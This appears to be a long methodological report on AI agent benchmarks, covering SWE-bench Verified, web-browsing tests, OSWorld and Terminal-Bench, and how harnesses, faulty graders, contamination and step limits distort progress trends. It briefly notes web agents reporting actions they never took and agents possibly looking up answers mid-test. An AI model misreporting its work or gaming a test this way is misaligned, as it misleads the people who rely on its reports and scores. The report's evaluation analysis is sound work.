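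Developers have also left tasks out. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Developers usually omit tasks because they do not run reliably on the company's computers, and Epoch AI also excludes 16. These omissions probably matter less than they might seem to. GPT-5's reported score was 74.9 percent, and it would have been 71.5 percent if the model had failed all 23 missing tasks. Epoch AI estimates that its own exclusions would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.

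### Many models under one harness

Separating a model's effect on scores from its harness's effect requires testing many models with the same harness, which was rare until 2025. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) chose nine agentic benchmarks and nine models, and found that four or more of those models had been tested with the same harness on only two of the benchmarks. They filled the gaps with 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000.

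The SWE-bench team keeps a "bash-only" leaderboard, on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. This harness gives the model only a bash command line and shows it the result of each command. Vals AI, a company that tests models, used the same harness for nearly all the results in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

The table sets these runs beside the developers' own figures, mostly from public trackers such as There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* and Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*. The older bash-only scores come from UW-Madison Data Science's teaching page *SWE-bench*, and the newer ones from gu-log's blog post *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). The two bash-only columns are not strictly comparable, because version 2 of the harness takes commands from the model differently than version 1 did.

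| Model | Released | Developer | Bash-only, earlier | Bash-only, February 2026 | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 74.9 | 65.0 | – | 69.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 77.2 | 70.6 | 71.4 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 76.3 | – | – | 69.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.2 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9 | 74.4 | 76.8 | 76.4 |
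| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 80.0 | – | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 80.8 | – | 75.6 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 87.6 | – | – | 82.0 |

The developers' scores are between 2.6 and 7.2 points higher than Vals AI's for every model except Gemini 3 Pro, but the two sets of scores rise at almost the same rate over the long run. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.7, a little over eight months, the developers' scores rise by 12.7 points and Vals AI's by 13.0, or 18 and 19 points a year. A favourable harness raises scores, but if every developer uses one, it does not increase the rate of improvement.

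The two records differ more over shorter periods. The three Claude Opus models came out about ten weeks apart. In Anthropic's figures, the score fell by 0.1 points and then rose by 6.8, so a reader of the launch announcements would have seen a stall followed by a leap. Vals AI measured gains of 1.8 and 3.8 points, but the bash-only leaderboard is consistent with a stall, as it placed Opus 4.6 slightly below Opus 4.5. With 500 tasks, each of these scores has a standard error of nearly two points, so neither the 0.1-point drop nor the 1.8-point gain is strong evidence about progress over the first interval.

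A fixed harness can also change which models set records. GPT-5's 74.9 percent looked like a small step forward in August 2025. When the SWE-bench team ran the model in mini-SWE-agent, it scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4 and below the 67.6 percent of Claude Opus 4, which had come out in May. GPT-5 therefore does not appear on the bash-only frontier line, which rises by 6.8 points in the six months from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, or about 13 points a year.

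The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests each model in more than one harness. On *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a random subset of 50 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72 percent in SWE-agent and 40 percent in a general-purpose harness. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released seven months earlier, scored 24 and 2 percent. The gain between the two models is therefore 48 points in SWE-agent and 38 in the other harness. Two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 with the same settings scored 54 and 68 percent, so chance could explain the 10-point difference between those gains, but it could not easily explain the 32-point difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores in the two harnesses.

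### What a fixed harness leaves in

Comparisons between models can be biased even when every model runs in the same harness. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that changing the harness moved scores on Verified by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. These differences are about as large as the whole gain from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI concludes that the harness determines the result as much as the model's ability does.

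It is hard to guess which harness will produce the higher score. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent in mini-SWE-agent, which uses a simple command line, and 76.4 percent in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. On the newer SWE-bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found the reverse, with GPT-5.4 scoring 54.7 percent in Codex and 50.5 percent in Terminus-2, a command-line harness.

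In the same tests on SWE-bench Pro, Codex improved GPT-5's score by about 25 points over Terminus-2, but it improved GPT-5.4's by only about 4. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 therefore looks about 21 points larger with Terminus-2, a fixed command-line harness, than with Codex. GPT-5.4 copes much better with a bare command line. That is a real improvement, but programmers who had been using Codex all along would have noticed far less of it.

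Independent testers also improve their harnesses. Epoch AI upgraded its harness, computing environment and token limits in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. It re-ran key models and removed the older results from the default view. If it had added new models to the old chart, readers would have mistaken the upgrade for progress. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two of the new scores, 68 percent for GPT-5.1 and 74 percent for GPT-5.2. That is a gain of 6 points, compared with 3.7 in OpenAI's own figures.

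### When models join the leaderboard late

Unlike launch-day scores, independent runs have the weakness of arriving after the model's release, with a delay that varies. Suppose a developer releases models at months 0, 6 and 12 that score 20, 35 and 50 percent. The true rate of progress is 30 points a year. If a leaderboard adds the first model six months late, the second three months late and the third on its release day, the entries appear at months 6, 9 and 12.

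| Model | Released (month) | Added to leaderboard (month) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 20% |
| Second | 6 | 9 | 35% |
| Third | 12 | 12 | 50% |

When plotted by date of entry, the scores appear to rise 30 points in six months, or 60 points a year. In general, the apparent rate is the true rate multiplied by the time between releases and divided by the time between entries. A constant delay doesn't change the apparent rate, since it shifts every date by the same amount. Progress looks faster when delays shrink and slower when they grow.

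Staggered entry can also make progress appear to accelerate within a single chart. If the delays are six, six and three months, the entries fall at months 6, 12 and 15. The apparent rate is 30 points a year between the first two entries and 60 between the last two, although the models improved at a constant rate.

Delays in testing new models are likely to shrink as testing gets easier. Kapoor and colleagues say leaderboards often lack the latest models because running an agentic benchmark one task at a time can take weeks. Their system finishes in hours by running hundreds of virtual machines in parallel. Adopting such a system midway through a series of results could make progress falsely appear to speed up.

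On the bash-only leaderboard, the delay between a model's release and its entry can vary widely. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 but could not be entered until July, when mini-SWE-agent was created. The team published GPT-5's results the day after that model's release in August. If Claude Opus 4.5 was added as quickly in November, the two Opus models were entered about four months apart, although they were released six months apart. Their scores would then appear to rise by 20 points a year by entry date, compared with 13 by release date.

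*SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) notes that the official leaderboard is "infrequently updated" and that the team had just run the whole current generation of models at once. A chart by date of entry would show models released in several different months as a vertical jump on one day in February. Plotting by release date, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard does, avoids this problem but still leaves gaps where models were never tested.

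### Faulty tests and leaked answers

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) begins by noting that the record had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. The company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

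Its staff took the 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent). The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In a task from the Python tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In other tasks, the tests checked for features that were not described in the issue.

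OpenAI describes the faulty tasks, which make up 16.4 percent of the 500, as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. A model that worked only from the issue and the code should therefore have levelled off at around 84 percent. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks had errors, which would put the ceiling between 90 and 95 percent.

The tests can be too lenient as well. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of three of the 12 projects to review patches from five models, covering 95 tasks and mixed with the original human fixes. The maintainers would have rejected many of the patches that had passed the tests. A rising score can therefore include patches that maintainers would reject.

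OpenAI's other reason for giving up the benchmark was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their answers during training. The projects and their fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the web framework Django had added this setting around version 4.1, so the model was drawing on knowledge of later releases.

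To see how common contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question models from three companies about every task, for up to 15 turns each. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, though a second model checked the strongest cases for hints that gave too much away. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so the results don't show how many points contamination adds. As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases.

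### The climb to 97 percent

Scores then rose faster than before. Anthropic reported 87.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and Steel.dev lists 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos. By 1 September Vals AI had measured 97.0 percent for Claude Opus 5, 96.4 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, all using mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI declared the benchmark saturated and stopped running it on new models.

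At face value, this is the strongest sign of acceleration in the benchmark's history. Under Vals AI's fixed harness, the best score rose by 13 points in the eight months to April 2026, a rate of 19 points a year, and by another 15 in the four and a half months to September, a rate of about 40. If scores follow an S-shaped curve, gains should shrink this close to the ceiling. In log-odds, the rate rose from about 1 unit a year to more than 5.

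But a score of 97 percent leaves only 15 failed tasks, so Claude Opus 5 passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI judged faulty, whose tests a correct solution would often fail. Some of those passes may come from a better sense of how each project's programmers name things, or from memory of the original fixes. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too strict. An agent with a command line may also find the answer during the test. The Center for AI Safety warns that harnesses such as mini-SWE-agent may let a model search the internet or read later changes in the project's history. Epoch AI blocks both routes.

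Vals AI's results by difficulty add to the doubt. GPT-5 solved 84 percent of the tasks that a programmer could fix within 15 minutes and 26 percent of those that would take one to four hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97 percent of the short tasks and all of the longer ones. The longer group has only 42 tasks, and a very capable model might be able to solve them all. Still, a model would normally solve a somewhat smaller share of the longer tasks unless it had memorized the fixes.

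The growth in scores up to April 2026 is more trustworthy because they were still below 84 percent, though contamination had already begun. Scores rose about 19 points a year in a fixed harness. Vals AI's list includes no models from 2023, so it cannot extend that rate back to the period the AI Index covers.

Whether progress accelerated within those eight months depends on the highest achievable score. The Vals AI score rose 7.4 points from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, in three and a half months, and another 5.6 points by Opus 4.7, in a little under five. Growth in log-odds slowed from about 1.3 units a year to 0.9 if the ceiling is 100 percent, but sped up from 2.7 to 4.0 if the faulty tasks limit scores to 83.6 percent.

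## Web-browsing agents: reported gains that shrank on re-testing

On SWE-bench Verified, developers reported higher scores than independent testers did, but both sets of scores rose at about the same rate. Re-testing reduced the apparent gains much more for agents that browse the web. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested six of these agents on new tasks. Two agents with reported scores of 73 and 89 percent solved 30 percent or less of the new tasks, no better than an agent from early 2024.

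### Why WebVoyager was easy

Most of the reported scores came from WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking and BBC News. He, Yao and colleagues (2024) adapted some tasks from an older dataset, Mind2Web, had GPT-4 Turbo write many more in the same style, and checked the results by hand. Their own agent solved 59.1 percent of the tasks. This was unusually high for a launch score and already past the steepest point of the S-curve, yet reported scores still climbed to 89 percent by the end of 2024.

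Many WebVoyager tasks needed little browsing. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that wrote a Google query, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks. WebVoyager was supposed to test whether agents could find their way around websites, whereas benchmarks such as BrowseComp test search directly.

The grading was also lenient. People graded the main results of He and colleagues, who also offered GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, as a cheaper judge. Given the task, the agent's answer and the screenshots, GPT-4V agreed with people 85.3 percent of the time. The pass rate still depended on the model used as judge, since GPT-4V passed 57.1 percent of one set of runs and GPT-4o passed 63.0 percent of the same set. When Xue and colleagues applied this method to their own tasks with GPT-4o, it agreed with people on only 73.9 percent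 of runs. Agents often ended by describing things they had not done, and the judge accepted these descriptions as true.

The 89.1 percent came from Browser Use, a company that makes an open-source harness. Its co-founder, Zunic, explains in *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent* that the company removed 55 tasks, many of them impossible because the websites had changed. If the agent had failed all 55, it would have scored about 81 percent. Staff also reviewed the runs that the judge had marked as failed or uncertain, but not those it had passed, so they could correct false failures but not false successes.

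### A harder test, graded by people

Xue and colleagues' replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. In one, the agent must find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. The researchers checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web and found that 47 percent were invalid or had outdated solutions. They then took or adapted 225 tasks from Mind2Web and a later version of it, and wrote 75 new ones. The simple search agent solved 22 of 100 sampled tasks.

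The benchmark excludes tasks that were ambiguous, broken or on sites that block bots, but not tasks that agents at the time could solve. Later gains on it are therefore unlikely to come from regression to the mean.

At least two people graded every run from the screenshots and the agent's actions, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers also built an automatic judge, WebJudge, which lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and then grades the run without access to the agent's final answer. When WebJudge ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, its grades matched the human grades on 85.7 percent of runs, and the success rates it produced differed from the human ones by 3.8 percentage points on average.

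The table compares the re-test with the earlier claims. Agent-E's reported score comes from Steel.dev's tracker. The tracker also lists 52 percent for Claude 3.5, but a claim by Kura, a startup with a rival agent, implies 56 percent. Operator's score comes from OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025).

| Agent | Released | Model in the re-test | Reported on WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web, graded by people |
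|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | Early 2024 | GPT-4o | – | 30.7 |
| Agent-E | July 2024 | GPT-4o | 73.1 | 28.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52 or 56 | 29.0 |
| Browser Use | Late 2024 | GPT-4o | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| Operator | January 2025 | OpenAI's own | 87.0 | 61.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 56.3 |

Scores fell by different amounts on the re-test, about 26 points for Operator and 59 for Browser Use, so the trend changed too. On WebVoyager, Browser Use appeared slightly better than Operator and more than 30 points better than Claude 3.5, but on the re-test it solved half as many tasks as Operator and about as many as Claude 3.5. The re-test had 300 tasks, so each score has a standard error of nearly three points, and the four lower-scoring agents are effectively tied.

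Lenient grading explains at most about half of Browser Use's drop. The WebVoyager judge, running on GPT-4o, disagreed with people on 28.7 percent of Browser Use's re-test runs. Even if every disagreement was a false success, the judge would have passed only 58.7 percent of the runs. At least 30 points of the drop must therefore come from other differences, such as harder tasks and an instruction not to use Google Search. Xue and colleagues also stopped the three GPT-4o agents after 25 steps, which may have kept Browser Use from finishing some tasks. On WebVoyager, it had averaged 36 steps on Google Flights and 33 on Booking.

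### Real progress, but later

The best reported score rose by 30 percentage points during 2024, from 59 to 89 percent. On the re-test, the best score stayed at about 30 percent through 2024, then jumped by 31 points when Operator appeared in January 2025. The total rise was almost the same, but it came later and from different agents. The re-test contradicts the reported pattern of steady gains through 2024, but it does not show that web agents had stopped improving.

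The flat stretch is mostly a comparison of harnesses, since SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use all ran on the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o. SeeAct is older than GPT-4o, so running it on the newer model may have raised its score and hidden some of the year's progress. The effect was probably small, because when He et al. tested GPT-4V and GPT-4o in their own harness, GPT-4o scored slightly lower, at 55.5 percent against 57.1.

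Some of the researchers had also built SeeAct and Mind2Web, so a second measurement is useful. For their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues ran SeeAct and Browser Use with 12 models and found no consistent advantage for Browser Use, the newer harness. On the leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0 percent in Browser Use and 36.7 in SeeAct, while GPT-5 scored 32.0 in Browser Use and 42.3 in SeeAct.

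Operator's lead probably comes largely from training. OpenAI combined GPT-4o's ability to read images with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, and trained the resulting model to use a screen, mouse and keyboard. Operator also had more time, and spent up to 44 minutes on some tasks. But even on tasks that people finish in five steps or fewer, where a 25-step limit should matter little, Operator solved 83.1 percent, compared with 60.2 percent for SeeAct.

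Claude 3.7's improvement depended on how it operated the browser. Without extended reasoning, it scored 56.3 percent in the re-test, where it controlled a desktop browser through screenshots, but only 38.3 percent with Browser Use and 28.3 percent with SeeAct in the Princeton runs. The two groups may have graded differently, but an analyst who had only the SeeAct result would have seen no progress since early 2024.

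The choice of models also affected the main finding. In the first version of their paper, from April 2025, Xue and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 because it had a WebVoyager score to compare with, and reported that only Operator beat SeeAct. Claude 3.7 had already been out for more than a month, and when they added it, it also beat SeeAct.

### WebArena's strict graders

*WebArena* (2023) replaces live websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site, with copies on the tester's own computers, so the pages stay the same and no site blocks the agent. Programs grade its 812 tasks by matching the text of an answer or checking what the agent changed. According to Steel.dev's *WebArena*, the best agent at launch, based on GPT-4, solved 14.41 percent, while people solved 78.24 percent.

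These graders tend to err in the opposite direction from WebVoyager's. *AgentOccam* (2024) lists typos in the answer keys and graders that rejected an answer for being more complete than the expected one. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) corrected 39 of the 165 tasks it selected for a smaller version, WebArena-Lite. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports 134 tasks with wrong labels or faulty grading and estimates that scores would stall at around 80 percent. Those tasks are 16.5 percent of the 812, so the ceiling may be closer to 84 percent.

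Strict grading can make progress look smaller than it is. Xue and colleagues reproduce figures from another group's collection of agent runs, in which people and WebArena's own programs graded the same runs. The programs passed 25.6 percent of GPT-4o's runs and 30.8 percent of Claude 3.7's, a difference of about 5 points. People passed 42.3 and 55.1 percent, a difference of about 13 points. In log-odds, the newer model's lead was twice as large when people graded.

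Researchers have corrected these errors in different ways, so scores labelled "WebArena" do not always refer to the same test. *Surfer 2* (2025) fixed 71 tasks before testing its own agent. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) had people review every failed run and overturn a failure only if the agent clearly met the task's requirements. Like Browser Use's review, this audit can only raise scores, but it also reports the original score.

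The most thorough repair is *WebArena Verified*, released in December 2025 by the software company ServiceNow. ServiceNow's team audited all 812 tasks, clarified instructions and replaced loose text matching with stricter comparisons that still accept different formats. Even this version is no longer fully reproducible. In October 2026, *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia they needed could no longer be downloaded.

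Nearly all later scores on the original WebArena come from the agents' own developers. The table shows selected records from Steel.dev, along with the launch score.

| Date | Agent | Score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | GPT-4 agent | 14.4 | WebArena's creators |
| August 2024 | Jace.AI | 57.1 | Developer |
| January 2025 | Operator | 58.1 | OpenAI |
| February 2025 | CUGA | 61.7 | IBM |
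| December 2025 | ColorBrowserAgent, with GPT-5 | 71.2 | Developer |
| February 2026 | WebTactix, with DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.3 | Developer |

Steel.dev's list had no higher score by mid-October 2026. WebTactix's figure leaves out 13 tasks, and on all 812 it would be 73.2 percent.

The record rose by 43 points in the first 13 months and by 17 points in the next 18 months. Growth in log-odds fell to about a quarter of its earlier rate if the highest possible score is 100 percent, or to between 40 and 50 percent of that rate if faulty tasks limit scores to between 80 and 84 percent. The slowdown may reflect less effort by the leading laboratories, since most of the later records come from small teams that built new harnesses around existing models.

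### Online-Mind2Web in late 2026

The official Online-Mind2Web leaderboard still relies on human graders. They now work for Careerflow, a company that charges developers $3,500 to grade a full set of runs. In November 2026, Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* listed Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use at 69.0 percent. It listed a November 2025 version of Navigator, an agent from the startup Yutori, at 78.7 percent and a later version at 97.3 percent. Handoff, from the company Hark, led with 97.67 percent.

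These scores suggest a real acceleration. The human-graded record rose by about 0.8 log-odds from Operator in January 2025 to the first Navigator in November, then by another 2.4 over the following year. Handoff failed only seven tasks, so the second figure is imprecise, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A more serious problem is that the tasks are public, so developers can tune their agents to them.

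In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller describes such tuning at Browser Use, which had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeatedly test and rewrite the company's harness. The biggest gain came from letting the model write Python to extract data from pages instead of only clicking and typing. Müller acknowledges that the process tends to overfit to individual tasks, and says the company checked its changes on tasks not used in the loop. The resulting agent scored 97 percent, as measured by the company's own judge.

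Other developers also grade their own agents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reports 92.8 percent for that model and 70.9 percent for the agent in its Atlas browser, but OpenAI did not publish its judge or the results for each task. In the same announcement, GPT-5.4 scored 67.3 percent on WebArena-Verified, only 1.9 points more than GPT-5.2. The baselines differ, but a reader could conclude from the first result that web browsing had improved greatly and from the second that it had barely improved.

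Changing the judge can reverse a trend. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* reports that when Yutori tested two generations of Claude, WebJudge's scores rose from 47.7 percent for Claude 4.0 to 59.3 percent for Claude 4.5, while human graders' scores fell from 61.0 to 55.0 percent. Zunic's *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark* describes another test, in which Browser Use had 11 judges grade the same 104 finished runs. The success rate ranged from 62.5 to 83.7 percent depending on the judge.

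The human-graded scores avoid most of this uncertainty, but they come from different harnesses, so a higher score could reflect a better model or better tuning. The Princeton runs could help because they used the same two harnesses throughout, but the team has paused its updates, and the newest model on its list is GPT-5, from August 2025.

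## OSWorld and Terminal-Bench: scores that move when the rules change

A benchmark's maintainers can raise scores without any new model by repairing faulty tasks or by giving agents more steps, time or memory. OSWorld, which tests agents on a desktop computer, and Terminal-Bench, which tests them at a command line, have both changed in these ways. A chart of either benchmark's scores over time may therefore combine results from different versions of the test.

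### Operating a desktop computer

OSWorld gives the agent a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that runs Ubuntu Linux with programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. The agent looks at screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard by writing short Python commands. In one task, it has to duplicate the last two slides of an open presentation. A program then checks whether the machine's final state is correct, regardless of how the agent got there.

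*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced 369 computer-use tasks in April 2024. The best model completed 12.24 percent of them, and people completed 72.36 percent. Testers may leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive, so some later scores cover only 361 tasks.

Epoch AI later went through every task and found most of them simple by human standards. The median task takes six actions, such as clicks and key presses, and only 12 percent take more than 20. About 15 percent need only a terminal. In another 30 percent, the agent can replace much of the clicking with Python scripts, for instance to fill blank spreadsheet cells. A higher score may therefore come from better programming rather than better use of a screen. Many instructions are also vague. One task is to align a textbox, and one of Epoch AI's two reviewers could not tell whether that meant the box or the text inside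 it.

### The 2025 repair

XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, released a repaired version in July 2025. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025) reports that the group spent more than 400 hours checking the original benchmark before its launch but had since collected about 300 reports of problems. Some websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors, and some graders rejected valid solutions. For example, one task asks the agent to double-space two paragraphs, and the grader now accepts the result whether or not the agent also changes the empty line between them.

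XLANG Lab wrote that it mainly changed the graders, so that old and new scores would stay continuous. Epoch AI describes a larger change, with updates to most of the instructions in July and to another 10 percent in the following months. If new wording makes an impossible task possible, scores rise even though the models have not improved.

When XLANG Lab tested current agents on the repaired tasks, it took the higher scores as a sign of "accelerating progress". But its announcement does not compare them with the same agents' scores on the old tasks, so the effect of the repair is unknown. The lab also calculated that the best agent, at 60.76 percent, had reached 84.4 percent of human capability. This overstates the agent's performance relative to people, who took the test with its original faults and would probably score higher on the repaired version.

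### A record line made of different tests

The table below shows selected high scores by result date. The scores that XLANG Lab measured or verified come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official list. The others come from LLM Stats' *OSWorld Extended* for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, and, for OSWorld 2.0, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, which also lists leaders on other benchmarks.

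| Date | Agent | Score | Version | Step limit | Harness | Measured by | Comparable with the row above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model at launch | 12.2 | Original | – | Creators' own | OSWorld's creators | |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0 | Original | – | – | Probably Anthropic | No: different tester |
| July 2025 | GTA1 with o3 | 53.1 | Verified | 100 | Can run code | XLANG Lab | No: repaired tasks |
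| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8 | Verified | 150 | Can run code | XLANG Lab | Nearly: 59.9 at 100 steps |
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 69.9 | Verified | 100 | Can run code, ten attempts | XLANG Lab | No: 62.6 with one attempt |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6 | Verified | 100 | Can run code, ten attempts | XLANG Lab | Yes |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5 | Verified | 100 | Can run code, one attempt | XLANG Lab | No: one attempt |
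| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 79.6 | Probably Verified | 100 | Mouse and keyboard | Anthropic | No: different harness and tester |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6 | Verified | 100 | Can run code | XLANG Lab | No: different harness and tester |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2 | Verified | 100 | Can run code | XLANG Lab | Yes, as complete agents |
| By autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 44.3 | OSWorld 2.0 | 500 | – | OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard | No: new tasks |

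Seven of the ten steps in this line join scores that are not comparable. The largest rise, from 22.0 to 53.1 percent, combines repaired tasks with a new model (o3) and a new harness (GTA1). The harness could account for most of the rise, because o3 without GTA1 scored 23.0 percent on the repaired tasks with the same step limit.

Harnesses also kept raising scores later, without any new model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.0 percent in the Agent S3 harness in December 2025, with one attempt per task, and 76.3 percent in the VLAA-GUI harness in April 2026.

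### How many steps the agent gets

A step is one turn in which the agent looks at the screen and acts. Agents get stuck, misclick and go back, so the step limit matters even though most tasks need fewer than ten actions. XLANG Lab ran several models without any extra harness at three step limits.

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.1 | 17.2 | 23.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1 | 35.8 | 35.6 |
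| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2 | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 58.1 | 62.9 |

Raising OSWorld's step limit from 15 to 100 adds 20 points to Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, almost as much as the gain from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 when both are allowed 100 steps. The same change multiplies o3's score by two and a half.

The step limit also affects the apparent rate of progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about seven months apart, the score rose by 15.8 points at 15 steps and by 27.3 at 100, because the newer model made better use of the extra steps. The gain is also larger at 100 steps when measured in log-odds (1.1 against 0.7), so the S-shaped curve does not explain the difference. An analyst who compared the older model's score at 15 steps with the newer one's at 100 would report a rise of 35.8 points.

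### One family of models under one set of rules

Scores for Anthropic's Sonnet models make a cleaner series because XLANG Lab tested all of them at 100 steps, with mouse and keyboard only. The three in the table, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from February 2026, scored 35.6, 41.4, 62.9 and 72.1 percent, a rise of 36.5 points in a year. In log-odds, the models improved at about 1.0 unit a year, then 2.5, then 1.1, so progress sped up in the middle of 2025 and then slowed.

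The rate for the fast stretch is also uncertain, because XLANG Lab tested Claude Sonnet 4 in July 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of October, and it kept changing instructions after the July release. In the extreme case, where every change turned a failure into a success, the changes would account for 10 of the 21.5 points gained, or just under half. The rate would then fall from 2.5 units a year to about 1.3, close to the other two rates, and most of the acceleration would disappear.

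Later scores on the same tasks are close to the ceiling. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0 percent in August 2026 using only a mouse and keyboard. Epoch AI had estimated that about 10 percent of the tasks had serious errors, so the Intelligence-Indeed Agent's 90.2 percent may be about as high as a legitimate score can go. XLANG Lab had already released OSWorld 2.0 in June. It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI.

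### Terminal-Bench before and after a repair

OSWorld's maintainers published no before-and-after comparison, so readers can only guess how much the repair changed scores. Terminal-Bench's maintainers did publish one. Each Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, a self-contained software environment, a reference solution, a set of tests, and limits on time, processors and memory. Typical tasks include setting up a web server and training a small model.

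Terminal-Bench 2.0 appeared in November 2025 with 89 tasks. Its builders had reviewed the tasks by hand, checked them with language models and tried to cheat on them, but within months users had filed more than 50 fault reports. In May 2026 the maintainers released version 2.1, which fixed 28 of the tasks (31 percent).

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, ran 19 agents on both versions. This comes close to an experiment, since the models and harnesses stayed the same while the tasks changed. The largest gain, according to the release note from Terminal-Bench (2026), was 12.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. Most agents gained much less. The line that best fits all 19 is:

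new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

An agent that scored 60 percent on version 2.0 would score about 64.5 percent on version 2.1, and one that scored 80 percent would score about 85.3 percent. The two weakest agents scored lower on 2.1 than on 2.0. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs did little for agents that would have failed those tasks anyway.

Task-by-task results imply an average gain of about 4.2 points across the benchmark, and five tasks account for 3.4 of those points. On one of the five, which asks the agent to write a program that works in both C and Python, the pass rate rose from 5 to 80 percent after the maintainers changed only the tests. Agents had often solved these five tasks before the changes without getting credit.

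Pass rates fell on ten of the repaired tasks. In one document-formatting task, a broken build had left the grader without the correct answer, so it passed wrong outputs. After the repair, the pass rate dropped from 53.3 to 36.7 percent.

How maintainers repair a task also affects scores. When an instruction and a test disagree, they can either tell the agent what the test checks or make the test accept any correct solution. The Chinese developer Z.ai had used the first method in an earlier repair of version 2.0. Buchanan and colleagues preferred the second, because the first reveals part of the solution. Z.ai had also changed the software environments so they would run properly under Claude Code. Those changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4 to 57.9 percent.

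### More time and more memory

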